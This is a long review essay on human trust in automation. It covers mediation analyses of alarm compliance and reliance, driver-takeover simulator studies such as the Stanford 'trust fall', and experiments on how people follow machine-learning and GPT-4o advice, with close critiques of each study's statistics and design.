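Suppose an alarm system starts giving more false alarms, and its reliability falls from 90 per cent to 60. Operators used to answer 90 per cent of its alarms and now answer 70. A mediation analysis estimates how much of that 20-point drop occurred because operators trusted the system less.

The analyst first measures how far trust falls when the alarm gets worse, say by 24 points out of 100. The next step is to compare operators who worked with the same alarm and see whether those who trust it more also comply more. Suppose each extra point of trust goes with an extra half a percentage point of compliance. The drop of 24 points in trust should then account for a drop of 12 points in compliance, which analysts call the indirect effect. The remaining 8 points are the direct effect, the part that trust does not account for. In symbols, if X stands for the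 change in the alarm, T for trust and C for compliance:

T = constant + aX + chance

C = constant + c′X + bT + chance

The indirect effect through trust is a × b, or −24 × 0.5 = −12. Adding the direct effect, c′ = −8, gives a total effect (c′ + ab) of −20. Analysts call this partial mediation because a direct effect remains. If trust accounted for the whole drop, they would call it full mediation.

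A fall in trust does not by itself produce an indirect effect. If trust fell by 24 points but operators with high trust complied no more than those with low trust, b would be zero and so would the indirect effect.

### Trust as a mediator in 2015

Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of Trust as a Mediator*, applied this method to alarms. Forty-four participants flew a simulated aircraft as their main task and dealt with a signalling system as a second task. Each participant used one system that was 90 per cent reliable and another that was 60 per cent reliable. The systems' errors were mostly false alarms for some participants and mostly misses for others. The researchers asked participants about their trust halfway through the session, so that they measured it before some of the behaviour it was supposed to explain.

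Trust partially mediated the effect of reliability on how often participants agreed with the system, but not its effect on how quickly they reacted. Trust did not mediate any effect of error type on agreement or speed. In the master's thesis on which the article was based, Chancey (2013) concluded that other factors might predict responses better, and warned against defining trust as a kind of behaviour.

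The equations may explain the result for error type. If false alarms and misses lower trust equally, then a, the difference in trust between the two groups, is zero, and trust cannot account for any difference in how the groups behave, however strongly it affects each person. It would be better to ask separately how much trust contributes to changes in behavior when false alarms become more frequent and when misses do.

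### Choice and risk in the 2017 experiment

Chancey, Bliss, Yamani and Handley (2017) tested their claim that trust mediates the effect of alarm errors on dependence only when the operator has a salient choice and faces some risk. In the article, they describe the risk as that of depending on the system, but in *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), a dissertation on the same study, Chancey describes it as the risk of not depending on it. A sounding alarm carries both risks, because a pilot who responds may be attending to a false alarm while the aircraft drifts, and one who ignores it may leave a real fault alone.

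Chancey predicted from these conditions that false alarms would affect compliance by changing trust, but that misses would not affect reliance in this way. An alarm interrupts the operator, who has to decide what to do about it. While the system is silent, nothing prompts a decision, and an operator can go on flying without ever considering whether the system has missed something.

The design was similar to that of the 2015 study, but with twice as many participants and two levels of risk. The 88 participants flew a simulated aircraft as their main task while also handling the signalling system. Everyone worked with one system that was 90 per cent reliable and another that was 60 per cent reliable. The systems were prone to false alarms for some participants and to misses for others, and half the participants were in a high-risk group and half in a low-risk group. Participants rated the system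 on Lee and See's three bases of trust (performance, process and purpose) using a 13-item questionnaire. Each item had a 12-point scale from "not descriptive" to "very descriptive".

Participants behaved as researchers had originally expected. Lower reliability reduced compliance only when the extra errors were false alarms, and reduced reliance only when they were misses. Participants also put more trust in the more reliable systems.

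Trust mediated the effect of false alarms on compliance, but the evidence favoured no such mediation for the effect of misses on reliance. Chancey and Handley used a Bayesian analysis because an ordinary test may find no effect simply because it has too little data. A Bayesian analysis compares how well the data fit models with and without the effect, so it can provide evidence that an effect is absent. They concluded that compliance and reliance do not reflect two types of trust.

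The results differed across the three bases of trust and between the two risk groups. In the high-risk group, false alarms affected compliance through purpose, the operator's view of what the designers built the system to do, and reliance through process, the operator's view of how the system works. Neither effect appeared in the low-risk group. The dissertation adds an analysis in which one basis of trust influences the next. In that analysis, false alarms affected both compliance and reliance through a chain that began with performance. Misses did not affect reliance through any of the three bases.

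Purpose plausibly plays a role because operators who believe an alarm exists to protect them, and that its designers preferred too many warnings to too few, have a reason to keep responding after several false alarms. These beliefs would matter more when ignoring an alarm could have bad consequences for the operator.

The effect on reliance is harder to understand because false alarms had no overall effect on it in this experiment. That is compatible with an indirect effect, because the total also includes a direct effect, which can cancel it out. For instance, false alarms might make operators doubt the system's method and so watch the instruments more, but also leave them less time to watch. The indirect effect may also have been too small to show in the total. Either way, the indirect effect narrows the gap between this experiment and that of Dixon and colleagues, whose students also had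 something to lose (their bonuses).

Chancey and Handley suggest revising training and design advice that assumes trust drives an operator's response whatever kind of error the system makes. If they are right, a manager whose staff ignore a system after many false alarms could try explaining why the alarms happen. A manager whose staff rely too heavily on a system when it is silent would gain little by lowering their trust in it, and might do better to schedule regular checks of the instruments.

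### A replication with drones

False alarms are usually easier to notice than misses, and this alone might explain any difference between their effects in earlier studies. *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, by Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), reports an experiment in which the two kinds of error were made equally noticeable. The 68 participants monitored drones with a collision-avoidance aid.

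Trust fell by a similar amount whether the aid was prone to misses or to false alarms, but participants complied more with the miss-prone aid and relied more on the false-alarm-prone one. A general fall in trust therefore can't explain the difference in behaviour by itself.

*The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (Yamani, 2025), a presentation of the same experiment, reports that trust mediated the effect of errors on compliance but not on reliance. Here, compliance meant agreeing with the aid when it gave a signal, and reliance meant agreeing with it when it did not. This matches the 2017 result with a different task, but the support is not fully independent, since Chancey and Yamani worked on both experiments and used the same trust questionnaire. The Illinois results show that agreement can stay the same while attention shifts, so the drone experiment does not show whether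 false alarms also made participants watch more closely.

Yamani also acknowledges that error rates of about 30 per cent are unrealistic. In the Illinois experiment, failures occurred on half of all trials, and the aid was wrong on 40 per cent of them. Such rates give researchers enough errors to analyse within an hour or two. In a real cockpit, an operator may go for months without seeing a miss, and may never learn how often the aid fails to warn of a problem.

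### What mediation cannot prove about cause

In these experiments the researchers controlled how often the system erred, so they could say with some confidence that errors caused changes in trust and behaviour. Because they did not control trust itself, the link from trust to compliance, the b in the equation, rests on a correlation between what people said and what they did.

Some participants may be more attentive than others. They would notice more of the false alarms, give the system lower ratings, and check the instruments before answering. Trust and compliance would then be correlated across participants even if trust had no influence on anyone's behaviour, and the analysis would show mediation. Differences in self-confidence or workload could have the same effect.

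Behaviour could also affect trust. A participant who has ignored a dozen alarms may call the system untrustworthy partly to justify ignoring them. Chancey and Bliss (2015) asked about trust halfway through, so the rating came before the behaviour in the second half. But people tend to carry on as they began, so habits from the first half could produce both the rating and the later behaviour.

Better evidence would come from changing operators' trust without changing the alarm. Dzindolet and colleagues did something similar when they explained to people why their aid for spotting camouflaged soldiers made errors. Researchers could explain the false alarms to half of the operators and see whether that half complies with the alarm more than the other half does.

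The way trust was measured weakens the finding that trust did not mediate the effect of misses. Participants rated the signalling system as a whole, rather than rating its alarms and its silences separately. Someone might think well of the system and its designers but still have learned to doubt it when it gives no alarm. The questionnaire might not detect that doubt, and the analysis would then show no mediation even if trust in the system's silence had changed. The Bayesian result supports the absence of mediation by trust as the questionnaire measured it, but the conclusion that there are not two types of trust goes beyond that evidence.

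An effect can be statistically significant in one risk group and fall just short in the other even when it is nearly the same size in both, especially with only 44 people in each group. To show that risk changes the effect, researchers have to test the difference between the two effects directly.

### How the laboratories created risk

Participants in a desktop flight simulator face no physical danger, so researchers have to create risk in another way. Sato, Yamani and colleagues (2019), in *Automation trust increases under high-workload multitasking scenarios involving risk*, describe one procedure and cite the 2017 experiment for it. They told the high-risk group that poor performance would mean a longer session, although they never carried out this threat. They gave no such warning to the low-risk group.

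The threat made participants feel more at risk. On a questionnaire about perceived risk, scored from 5 to 60, the high-risk group averaged 44 and the low-risk group 30. A score of 30 is close to the middle of the scale, so the low-risk group also felt some risk, and the comparison cannot show what happens when an operator feels none.

Sato and colleagues used the procedure to test whether risk changes trust in a system that stays the same. Forty participants kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching four engine gauges. They had a warning light that was right 70 per cent of the time, and all of its errors were false alarms. Each participant did one 20-minute block with easy tracking and one with hard tracking, and rated their trust halfway through each.

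In the low-risk group, trust based on the light's performance was lower when tracking was hard (42.8) than when it was easier (46.3). In the high-risk group, it was higher when tracking was hard (48.5) than when it was easier (45.2). The data were about 4.6 times as likely if risk changed the effect of workload as if it did not, which is moderate evidence that it did. The evidence for a change within either group alone was weak. If the effect is real, high risk led people to trust the light more when they were busy, although it was equally reliable throughout. They may have judged it more generously because they needed its help more.

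This makes the 2017 result harder to interpret. Chancey and Handley treat risk as a condition under which trust affects behaviour, but risk may also change trust itself, as well as effort. People who expect to stay late if they do badly have a reason to concentrate, and perhaps to think harder about the questionnaire. Their ratings and responses would then vary less at random, making a link between trust and behaviour easier to detect even if it was just as strong in the other group.

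The threat also applied to the whole session, so a participant who ignored one true alarm did not lose a fixed number of minutes for it. Unless the scoring penalised misses more heavily, participants stood to lose no more by a miss than by a false alarm. For a pilot, the consequences are very unequal, because responding to a false warning of carburettor ice takes a moment of attention, while missing a true one can stop the engine. An experiment could come closer to this by charging participants different amounts for the two errors and collecting the money, which would also show whether trust matters more as the charge for a wrong decision rises.

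## Do drivers act as they say they trust?

Misplaced trust in an automated car can injure someone within seconds, a more serious risk than a threat to keep students late. Researchers can stage this danger safely in simulators and compare what drivers do with what they say about their trust. The two do not always match, and the same is true when people decide with a model's predictions.

In 2016 a team from Stanford University and Renault published an experiment called the trust fall, after the exercise in which someone falls backwards and counts on colleagues to catch them. Drivers first learned what an automated car could do, then met a sudden danger that the car would handle by itself. The researchers took doing nothing as a sign of trust and taking over as a sign of distrust.

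The Stanford team objected that nothing could happen to the participants in the plant experiments. A failed pump wasted simulated milk, but a driver in a convincing simulator feels personally threatened, so the decision to trust is more serious. This difference is especially important if trust affects behaviour only when there is risk, as Chancey and colleagues argued. The team also thought that people can reason about whether to trust a slow process, but fall back on training and bias when they have only a moment to react. A questionnaire about their beliefs might then be a poor predictor of what they would do.

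### How the trust fall worked

The 42 participants, half of them women, were between 18 and 74 years old. Each sat in a full-size car inside a simulator and supervised its automated driving. They could take over by pressing a button or a pedal, or by placing a hand on the touch-sensitive steering wheel.

Half the drivers had a more capable car than the other half. Each driver also had one of three dashboards, so there were seven drivers on average for each combination of car and dashboard. The simplest dashboard showed the route and whether the automation was on. Another added a general warning of hazards ahead, and the most detailed one showed what the car was about to do or what the driver should do. The drivers then learned from five events what their car could manage.

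| Event | Less capable car | More capable car |
|---|---|---|
| No lane markings | Shuts down and hands over | Keeps driving, weaving within the lane |
| Right lane closed for construction | Driver must change lanes | Changes lanes itself |
| Motorway exit | Driver must take the exit | Driver must take the exit |
| Red light | Stops, then shuts down | Stops, then drives on at green |
| Police car on the shoulder | Driver should change lanes | Changes lanes itself |
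| Another car cuts in (the "fall") | Avoids a collision | Avoids a collision |

In the last event, a car cut into the lane a short distance ahead. The researchers had programmed the scene to make a collision impossible, but the drivers could not have known this.

After each event, drivers answered one question on a tablet about whether they had expected the car to handle the situation or thought they would have to take control. At the end, they filled in a trust questionnaire three times, once each for the car's ability to sense its surroundings, make decisions and carry them out.

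### What the drivers did

Thirty of the 42 drivers took evasive action when the other car cut in. They included 17 of the 21 with the less capable car and 13 of the 21 with the more capable one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p ≈ .17). Scores on the trust questionnaire did not differ significantly between the two cars or among the three dashboards.

That does not show that stated trust does not depend on what a car can do. With 21 drivers in each group, the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it was large, at least about 0.9 standard deviations. Eye tracking showed that drivers looked at the road first and used the dashboard display only as a supplement.

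The teaching stage also did not go entirely to plan, because many drivers took over in situations that the car would have handled perfectly. They therefore never saw it succeed, much like a plant operator who switches off a controller after a few early faults. None of the five events showed how the car would respond to another vehicle cutting in. The less capable car had needed its driver's help in all five, so its drivers had good reason to step in at the sixth.

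### A table that does not match its text

The researchers also compared each driver's answer about the cut-in with what the driver had done. These are the totals as they printed them:

| Expected the car to act? | Did nothing | Intervened | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2 | 15 | 17 |
| No | 10 | 15 | 25 |

The researchers write that drivers would intervene even when they expected the car to cope, but that few did nothing when they thought they had to act. The table supports the first claim, since 15 of the 17 drivers who expected the car to act intervened. But 10 of the other 25 did nothing, and 40 per cent is too many to call few. The researchers also write that 13 of the 21 drivers of the more capable car held back, whereas the table shows that 13 acted and 8 held back. Only the table's figures are consistent with the total of 30 interventions they report.

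The most likely explanation is that the two row labels are reversed. In that case, 25 drivers expected the car to cope, and 15 of them intervened anyway. Of the 17 who thought they would have to act, only 2 did nothing, which is indeed a few. The results for the two cars also make more sense with the labels swapped. As printed, only 4 of the 21 drivers of the more capable car expected it to cope, compared with 13 of the 21 drivers of the less capable one, which would be a strange conclusion for them to draw from those five events. With the labels swapped, 17 drivers of the more capable car expected it to cope, compared with 8 drivers of the less capable one.

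Swapping the labels does not resolve every discrepancy. According to the sentence about the more capable car, 17 of its 21 drivers did not expect it to act, which matches the labels as printed. The same sentence's figure of 13 drivers holding back is wrong whether or not the labels are swapped. The swap is inferred from the arithmetic, and only the original data could confirm it.

Swapping the labels reverses the result. As printed, drivers who expected the car to cope were more likely to intervene (88 per cent) than those who did not (60 per cent). With the labels swapped, drivers who thought they would have to act intervened more often, so what drivers said loosely matched what they did. The researchers took a mismatch between words and actions as validating the trust fall as a separate measure of trust. Even a real mismatch would not do that, because two measures can also disagree when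 one of them is poor.

The statistical evidence for any link is weak. The researchers report a chi-squared value of 3.953 and a p-value of .047, just under the usual threshold of .05. Swapping the labels changes neither figure. But for small tables like this one, statisticians often apply a continuity correction, which lowers the chi-squared value to about 2.7 and raises the p-value to about .10. Fisher's exact test, also common for small samples, gives a p-value of about .08.

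The bias towards caution is better supported, but only if the labels are swapped. In that case, 17 drivers acted against their own answer, 15 by intervening and 2 by holding back. If both kinds of mismatch were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur in about two of every thousand experiments. With the labels as printed, the mismatches split 15 to 10, which shows no clear bias.

### Distrust, reflex or caution?

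Drivers reported their expectations after the event, and the researchers admit that what had just happened influenced the answers. A driver who left the car alone and watched it avoid the collision could easily remember having expected that, and one who braked could remember having known that braking would be necessary. Both kinds of hindsight would make drivers' stated expectations match their actions more closely than their actual expectations did. Hindsight is a weaker explanation for drivers who braked but still said they had expected the car to cope, since that answer made their own braking look unnecessary.

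A driver can sincerely report high trust in the car and still brake. Suppose needless braking counts as a loss of 1 and a crash as a loss of 200, and that braking would prevent the crash. If the driver is 95 per cent sure the car will cope, doing nothing carries an average loss of 10, compared with 1 for braking. Braking is the better choice unless the driver is more than 99.5 per cent sure. An intervention may therefore show only that the driver's trust fell short of near-certainty.

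Others may have braked out of habit. People who have spent years braking for cars that cut in will probably do so again before they think about the automation, just as passengers press an imaginary brake pedal even when they trust the driver. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), a review of methods, lists taking over as a sign of distrust but warns that behaviour also depends on workload and risk. If people rely more on themselves when the risk is high, then making the danger feel real, the main attraction of the trust fall, would by itself produce more interventions.

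Britten, Johns and colleagues (2023), in *Do you trust me?*, tested whether people would rely on a real car that appeared to drive itself. An experimenter in the back seat was driving it with hidden controls. Participants first spent about two hours on public roads, mostly in a mode that did not require them to watch the road. Then, on a test track in Virginia, a vehicle ahead moved to reveal a cardboard box, and the car either braked or swerved, fairly gently.

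Only 2 of the 34 drivers with usable video intervened, both by braking, but about a third reached for the steering wheel. In the Stanford car, where a hand on the wheel was enough to take over, many of those who reached for it might have counted as distrustful.

The low rate may have other causes. The manoeuvres were mild, and participants knew that the person behind them had a second set of controls for emergencies, so they may have been trusting the human backup. In one simulator study that Britten and colleagues cite, between 15.7 and 25.5 per cent of drivers intervened when the car braked for a vehicle cutting in. In another, over half intervened when the car was bringing itself to a safe state. Intervention rates range from 6 per cent to the trust fall's 71 per cent, so the proportion who intervene reflects the scene and the controls as much as trust in automated cars.

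A better way to separate distrust from reflex is to change what drivers believe without changing the car. A 2018 simulator experiment in Munich did this with 40 drivers, giving some an introduction that promoted trust in the car and others one that lowered it. When they later had to take over to avoid an obstacle, the trust-promoted group took 1.15 seconds longer on average. Six of them hit the obstacle, and nobody in the other group did. Beliefs therefore affected even a rapid response. But according to the published summary, the trust-promoted group was also more likely to overrule the car in two situations where taking over was optional. Trust should have the opposite effect, so the summary may have the groups reversed.

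### Drivers who waited too long

The trust fall can detect only the mistake of taking over from a car that would have coped. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) used a test track to study the opposite mistake, failing to take over from a car that would not cope. The researchers told drivers about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it. The drivers then supervised a reliable automated car for 30 minutes as it followed another vehicle, until that vehicle pulled out of the lane to reveal a stationary balloon car or a garbage bag. The automated car neither braked nor gave a warning, and 21 of 76 drivers crashed with their eyes on the object.

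These drivers' actions matched their stated trust in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021). After the event, each driver rated on a seven-point scale how far they had trusted the automation to handle it. Of the 46 high-trust drivers, 21 crashed, while none of the 26 low-trust drivers did. The typical high-trust driver began steering 1.1 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.9 seconds for the typical low-trust driver.

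The agreement may be partly because the question was about this particular danger, whereas the Stanford questionnaire was about the car's abilities in general. In Lee and See's terms, the question measured trust with much higher functional specificity. But hindsight could also have produced some of the agreement. A driver who has just hit a garbage bag without touching the brake would find it hard to say they had doubted the car, and Pipkorn and colleagues accept that the outcome may have influenced the ratings.

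High trust did not determine what a driver would do, either, as 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the object. Those who avoided it seemed to show surprise sooner than those who crashed, although the difference was not significant under the study's strict test. Some may have been watching the road more closely.

### When researchers ask

Trust can change during a single drive, so the timing of a questionnaire affects what it measures. To track these changes, researchers in two simulator experiments at Ulm University, published in 2019, paused the drive after each automatic overtaking manoeuvre and asked drivers to rate their trust from 1 to 7.

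In the first study, 31 drivers played Tetris while the car drove. When the car reached one of its limits and asked them to take over, their average trust fell from 5.5 to 5.3, then returned to 5.5 after the next manoeuvre. For sixteen of the drivers, the car also malfunctioned, slowing and stopping at the roadside. Their trust fell from 5.7 to 5.1, then returned to 5.7 just as quickly. After a second request to take over, trust fell again and had not recovered by the final rating.

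The second experiment tested whether explaining a malfunction in advance would protect trust. The researchers told some of the 47 drivers that glare from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors and trigger an emergency stop, and let them practise one. When the malfunction came, trust fell from 5.6 to 5.1 among drivers without the explanation, but only from 5.8 to 5.7 among those with it. Practice alone probably does not explain the smaller drop, because drivers in the first experiment had also practised a malfunction, without hearing the reason for it, and still lost trust. However, the two groups had only 11 and 12 drivers, and the researchers tested each group separately for a drop in trust but did not test whether one drop was larger than the other.

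A questionnaire at the end of the drive would have missed most of these dips in trust. The Stanford team gave its questionnaire after the cut-in, so the scores may not describe what drivers felt when they grabbed the wheel. The Ulm team did not measure whether drivers became readier to take over while their trust was low, and recommended that later studies also measure behaviour.

### Hands and eyes

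Measuring behaviour throughout the drive would avoid the problem of timing. Petkac, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation*, tried using the position of drivers' hands. They scored it from 1 (both hands resting away from the wheel) to 5 (at least one hand at the top), and took higher scores to mean lower trust. Their 25 drivers went through eight near misses in a simulator. Some had to supervise the car actively, and others only had to be ready to take over if the system signalled them to. The car behaved the same way for both groups.

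The active supervisors scored clearly higher on average (3.60) than the passive group (2.45), but the groups did not differ significantly on two trust questionnaires. Petkac and colleagues concluded that hand position reflects aspects of trust that questionnaires do not measure.

But the researchers had told the active group to keep their hands on the wheel, so the difference in hand scores may show only that this group followed instructions. The questionnaires may also disagree with the hand scores less than they seem to. On one questionnaire, the passive group averaged 8.53 and the active group 6.88, a gap of about half a standard deviation in the same direction as the hand scores. A sample of 25 is too small to distinguish a gap of that size from chance.

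The other results give little support to hand position as a measure of trust. Its only significant correlation with a questionnaire was in the wrong direction, since drivers in the passive group who reported more distrust kept their hands lower. Drivers' hands rose as each collision approached, which the researchers read as a loss of trust, but the effect was tiny. They report a p-value of .03, but the corrected degrees of freedom printed beside it give about .08. In the Swedish experiments, requiring drivers to hold the wheel did not make them steer around the object any sooner.

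Where drivers look may be a better guide to their trust than what they do in an emergency. *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023) cites a 2016 study by Hergeth and colleagues that found a strong relationship between drivers' stated trust and how often they checked on the automation. In the Munich experiment, drivers who reported more trust also spent less time looking at the road and more on another task. Muir and Moray had found the same pattern in their milk plant. Glancing at the road takes little effort and drivers do it often, so their glances reflect small differences in trust that a single emergency, with a crash at stake, would hide.

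## What have experiments found when people decide with a model's predictions?

Drivers can show doubt in an automated car by watching the road or taking the wheel, while people who decide with a model's predictions show it by keeping their own answer. The standard experiment on AI-assisted decisions focuses on whether people keep their answer.

In a typical experiment, a participant reads about a case, such as a person whose income they have to guess, and gives an answer. They then see the model's prediction and give a final answer, which can be their own or the model's. This usually repeats for tens of cases. Most participants are online workers who earn a few dollars and have no training in the task. The main measure is switching, which is how often participants adopt the model's answer when it differs from their first one. Yang and colleagues' picture task, described earlier, took the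 same form.

Some experiments show participants the prediction along with the case, without first asking for their own answer. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, warn that this design can make over-reliance look more common than it is, because participants have less reason to engage with the question.

In the AI experiments, each case is separate, so a wrong answer on one does not affect the next. Plant operators, by contrast, control a continuous process, where setting a pump too high leaves the vat low a few minutes later.

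Experiments often don't show participants how their decisions turned out. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, explain why people outside the laboratory may not find out either. An investor waits years to learn whether advice on a long-term investment was good, and a college never learns how an applicant it rejected would have done.

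### Stated and observed accuracy

Developers usually test a model on past cases it has not learned from and report the share it got right. Users then see how often it is right on their own cases. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) studied how each accuracy rate affects trust. For the first of three experiments, they recruited 1,994 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants read descriptions of 40 real speed dates and predicted whether one person would want to see the other again.

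The researchers told some participants that the model had scored 60, 70, 90 or 95 per cent on a large set of earlier cases, and gave others no figure. They had built four models with those scores and chosen cases on which all four gave the same predictions, so the claims were true and everyone saw the same advice. After 20 cases, a screen showed participants their own score and the model's, which was always 80 per cent.

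Before they saw this screen, participants who had been told 90 or 95 per cent switched more often than those told a lower figure or none. The stated figure accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in switching before the screen and 1.4 per cent after it. Offering half the participants 10 cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

People may have given too little weight to the stated accuracy. A score of 80 per cent on 20 cases is 16 right answers, and a model that is right 90 per cent of the time will get 16 or fewer in about 13 per cent of such runs. The researchers had tested each model on 500 cases, so adding another 20 would lower a 90 per cent score only to 89.6. But recent experience deserves more weight if the new cases differ from those in the test, as Yin and colleagues point out.

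In a second experiment, with 757 people, the model got either 11 or all 20 of the first 20 cases right. People had been told that its accuracy was 60 or 90 per cent. The stated figure still affected how often they switched to the model's answer after a perfect score, but had no detectable effect after a score of 11. It is sensible to discount a stated 90 per cent after a score of 11, because a model that accurate would get 11 or fewer right less than once in 10,000 runs of 20 cases. The third experiment, with 1,042 people, varied the model's score on the first 20 cases and then gave everyone the same predictions. People switched more often when the earlier score had been higher, whatever accuracy the researchers had stated.

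Like Lee and Moray's study in their pasteurisation plant, these experiments test how trust follows performance, but here people also learn the machine's reputation before they use it. In the first experiment, reliance may also have depended on trust minus self-confidence. People followed the model more after the feedback screen, even if they had heard that it was 95 per cent accurate and then saw it score 80 per cent. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done at least as well as the model, and Yin and colleagues suggest that people compared its score with their own. However, everyone saw the screen, so some of the rise could have come from tiredness or practice.

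Participants saw one feedback screen, halfway through, so the study can't show how far a single error lowers trust or how quickly trust recovers. They also rated how much they had trusted the model in each half at the end, when they knew how it had done.

### Confidence scores and explanations

An overall accuracy figure is the same for every case. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a confidence score for each prediction would help people decide when to follow the model. Their 72 participants used 1994 census data to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For each person, they saw eight attributes, such as age and occupation, and how many people in ten with each attribute earned that much. After 20 practice cases they did 40 more, with feedback on every one. The researchers drew equal numbers of cases from five bands of model confidence, from 50–60 per cent up to 90–100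 per cent.

Half the participants saw the model's confidence score, shown as how many times out of ten it was right on similar people. They switched to the model's answer much more often when its confidence was above 80 per cent. Those who did not see the score switched about equally often at every confidence level.

In half of the groups, participants had to decide, without seeing the model's prediction, whether to hand the case to the model. Of the choices studied in these experiments, this one most resembles an operator's choice between manual and automatic control. The scores had the same effect in these groups.

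But the confidence scores did not make people's final answers more accurate. Participants working alone were right 65 per cent of the time and the model 75 per cent, and the model did better in every confidence band. A participant who rightly doubted a prediction with 55 per cent confidence had no better answer to replace it with. To outperform the model, people would have needed information the model lacked. The researchers tried to give them this by withholding marital status from the model in half of the groups, but that cut its accuracy on test data only from 84 to 83 per cent, so the extra fact gave people little advantage.

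Zhang and colleagues also showed nine new participants a chart of how much each attribute had contributed to the prediction. These explanations had no visible effect on when people switched or on accuracy. Nine people are too few to rule out an effect, and the researchers recruited them separately instead of assigning people to the groups at random.

Other studies give better reasons to doubt that explanations help. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, found that people who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output, but did not follow it more closely. They were also worse at catching its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations did not change people's confidence in their decisions or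 how much they said they relied on the AI. On a scale from 10 to 50, average self-reported reliance was 32.0 without an explanation, and 33.4 and 33.9 with the two kinds tested.

Dzindolet and colleagues did raise reliance by explaining why their aid sometimes made mistakes. Zhang and colleagues' charts showed why the model had given a particular answer, which gave people a reason for the answer whether it was right or wrong.

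In Lee and See's terms, the question was whether the scores would give trust more specificity. But Zhang and colleagues measured only what people did, so we can't tell whether the scores changed their trust or just gave them a convenient rule. Participants also had no other task to attend to, unlike the pilots and students in the alarm experiments.

### Following wrong advice

Suresh and colleagues looked for what operator research calls misuse by choosing questions that a real model got wrong half the time. In their study, 175 adults answered 32 questions, identifying either which of two similar animals a picture showed or which of two photographs contained more people. They had no recommendation for some questions. For the rest, they saw a recommendation together with the question, so they did not answer on their own first.

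| Share of correct answers | Animals | Crowds |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 58.7% | 71.9% |
| Correct recommendation | 90.7% | 90.4% |
| Wrong recommendation | 21.9% | 35.4% |

Wrong recommendations cut accuracy by about 36 percentage points in both tasks. Suresh and colleagues conclude that people follow wrong recommendations even on tasks they mostly get right on their own.

That overstates the result for the animals. Suppose participants either knew the answer or guessed between the two options, with guessers right half the time. On the questions with wrong recommendations, people without advice scored 58.0 per cent, so they would have known the answer 16 per cent of the time. If everyone who was guessing followed the wrong advice and nobody else did, accuracy would fall to 16 per cent. It fell less than that, so guessers alone could explain the drop. The crowd questions are better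 evidence. By the same reasoning, people knew about 43 per cent of those answers, yet with wrong advice they got only 35 per cent right, so some must have given up an answer they knew.

People noticed some warning signs. In the animal task, they rejected 28 per cent of wrong recommendations when the model's probabilities were low and nearly equal, compared with 15 per cent when nothing looked odd. They rejected 9 per cent of correct recommendations.

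The researchers also made short videos about the model's design, training data, accuracy and prediction for the case. When participants had to watch them, they followed the recommendation 8 percentage points more often in the crowd task and were no better at resisting wrong advice. The 19 people who scored highest on both mathematics and machine learning were the best at resisting wrong advice, but when the advice was wrong, they too did significantly worse if they had to watch the videos.

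Participants received a $10 gift card however well they did, because the researchers did not want to encourage them to look up the pictures. They therefore lost no money by following bad advice. Since nobody answered before seeing the recommendation, the results don't show which individuals changed their minds.

### Judging a model by whether it agrees

Lu and Yin asked how people judge a model when they get no feedback on its accuracy. They suspected that people judge it by how often its predictions match their own in cases they feel sure about.

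Judging a model by how often it agrees with you can be reasonable. If a person is right with probability p, a model is right with probability q, and their mistakes are independent, the two agree on a two-option question with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Someone who is right 80 per cent of the time will agree with a 90 per cent accurate model on 74 per cent of cases, but with a 60 per cent accurate model on only 56 per cent. The method fails if the person is guessing, or if the person and the model tend to make the same mistakes.

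To test the idea, Lu and Yin used the speed dates again. In a pilot study, they identified cases on which most people confidently gave the same answer, which was sometimes wrong. They then gave 301 participants 20 such cases with one of three models. All three models were right on 70 per cent of the cases, but they agreed with the majority answer on 40, 70 or 100 per cent of them. Participants learned nothing about the model's accuracy or their own. In the last ten cases, which people found hard to judge, all three models gave the same predictions.

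People switched more often to the model that had agreed with them most than to the one that had agreed least, by about half a standard deviation. They also thought it was more accurate, although it was not. The same pattern appeared when its advice was wrong.

In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told 466 participants after the first 20 cases that the model had got either 50 or 80 per cent of them right. Once people knew the model's accuracy, it affected how much they relied on the model, and earlier agreement no longer had a detectable effect. This result helps to interpret Yin and colleagues' third experiment, in which the more accurate models probably agreed with participants more often, because Lu and Yin varied accuracy and agreement separately.

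Their third experiment tested whether people's confidence when they agree or disagree with a model affects how much they rely on it. Confident disagreement reduced reliance, but only among people who had mostly agreed with the model on cases they felt sure about. This finding is less secure because Lu and Yin analysed only the 308 of 402 participants who had agreed with the model on at most eight of the first 12 cases. They did this because the groups turned out to differ in how often they agreed with the model, but dropping people according to how they behaved during the experiment can undo the benefit of random assignment.

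In their milk plant study, Muir and Moray had asked a related question about what early trust is based on. Lu and Yin's experiments cover at most 30 cases, so they do not show how long people would keep judging a model by its agreement with them if they used it every day.

### Language models as advisers

A language model can argue for its answer, and it may sound certain when it is wrong. Bo and colleagues tested three ways of making people more careful with such advice. Their 400 online participants answered two reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered alone, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers made good and bad advice equally common, so the results do not measure how reliable GPT-4o was.

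One group saw the plain advice. A second also saw a reminder to check it, and a third saw shading on words the model had assigned a low probability. The fourth saw the argument or the steps of the calculation without the final answer.

The shading and the missing answer helped participants keep their own answer when the LSAT advice was wrong, but also tended to make them reject good advice. Only the reminder improved how they responded to both wrong and good advice, and only on the LSAT questions. There were just two of those questions, so the result may partly depend on which ones were used. Bo and colleagues also suspect that people would learn to ignore a reminder that appears every time, much as operators learn to ignore frequent false alarms.

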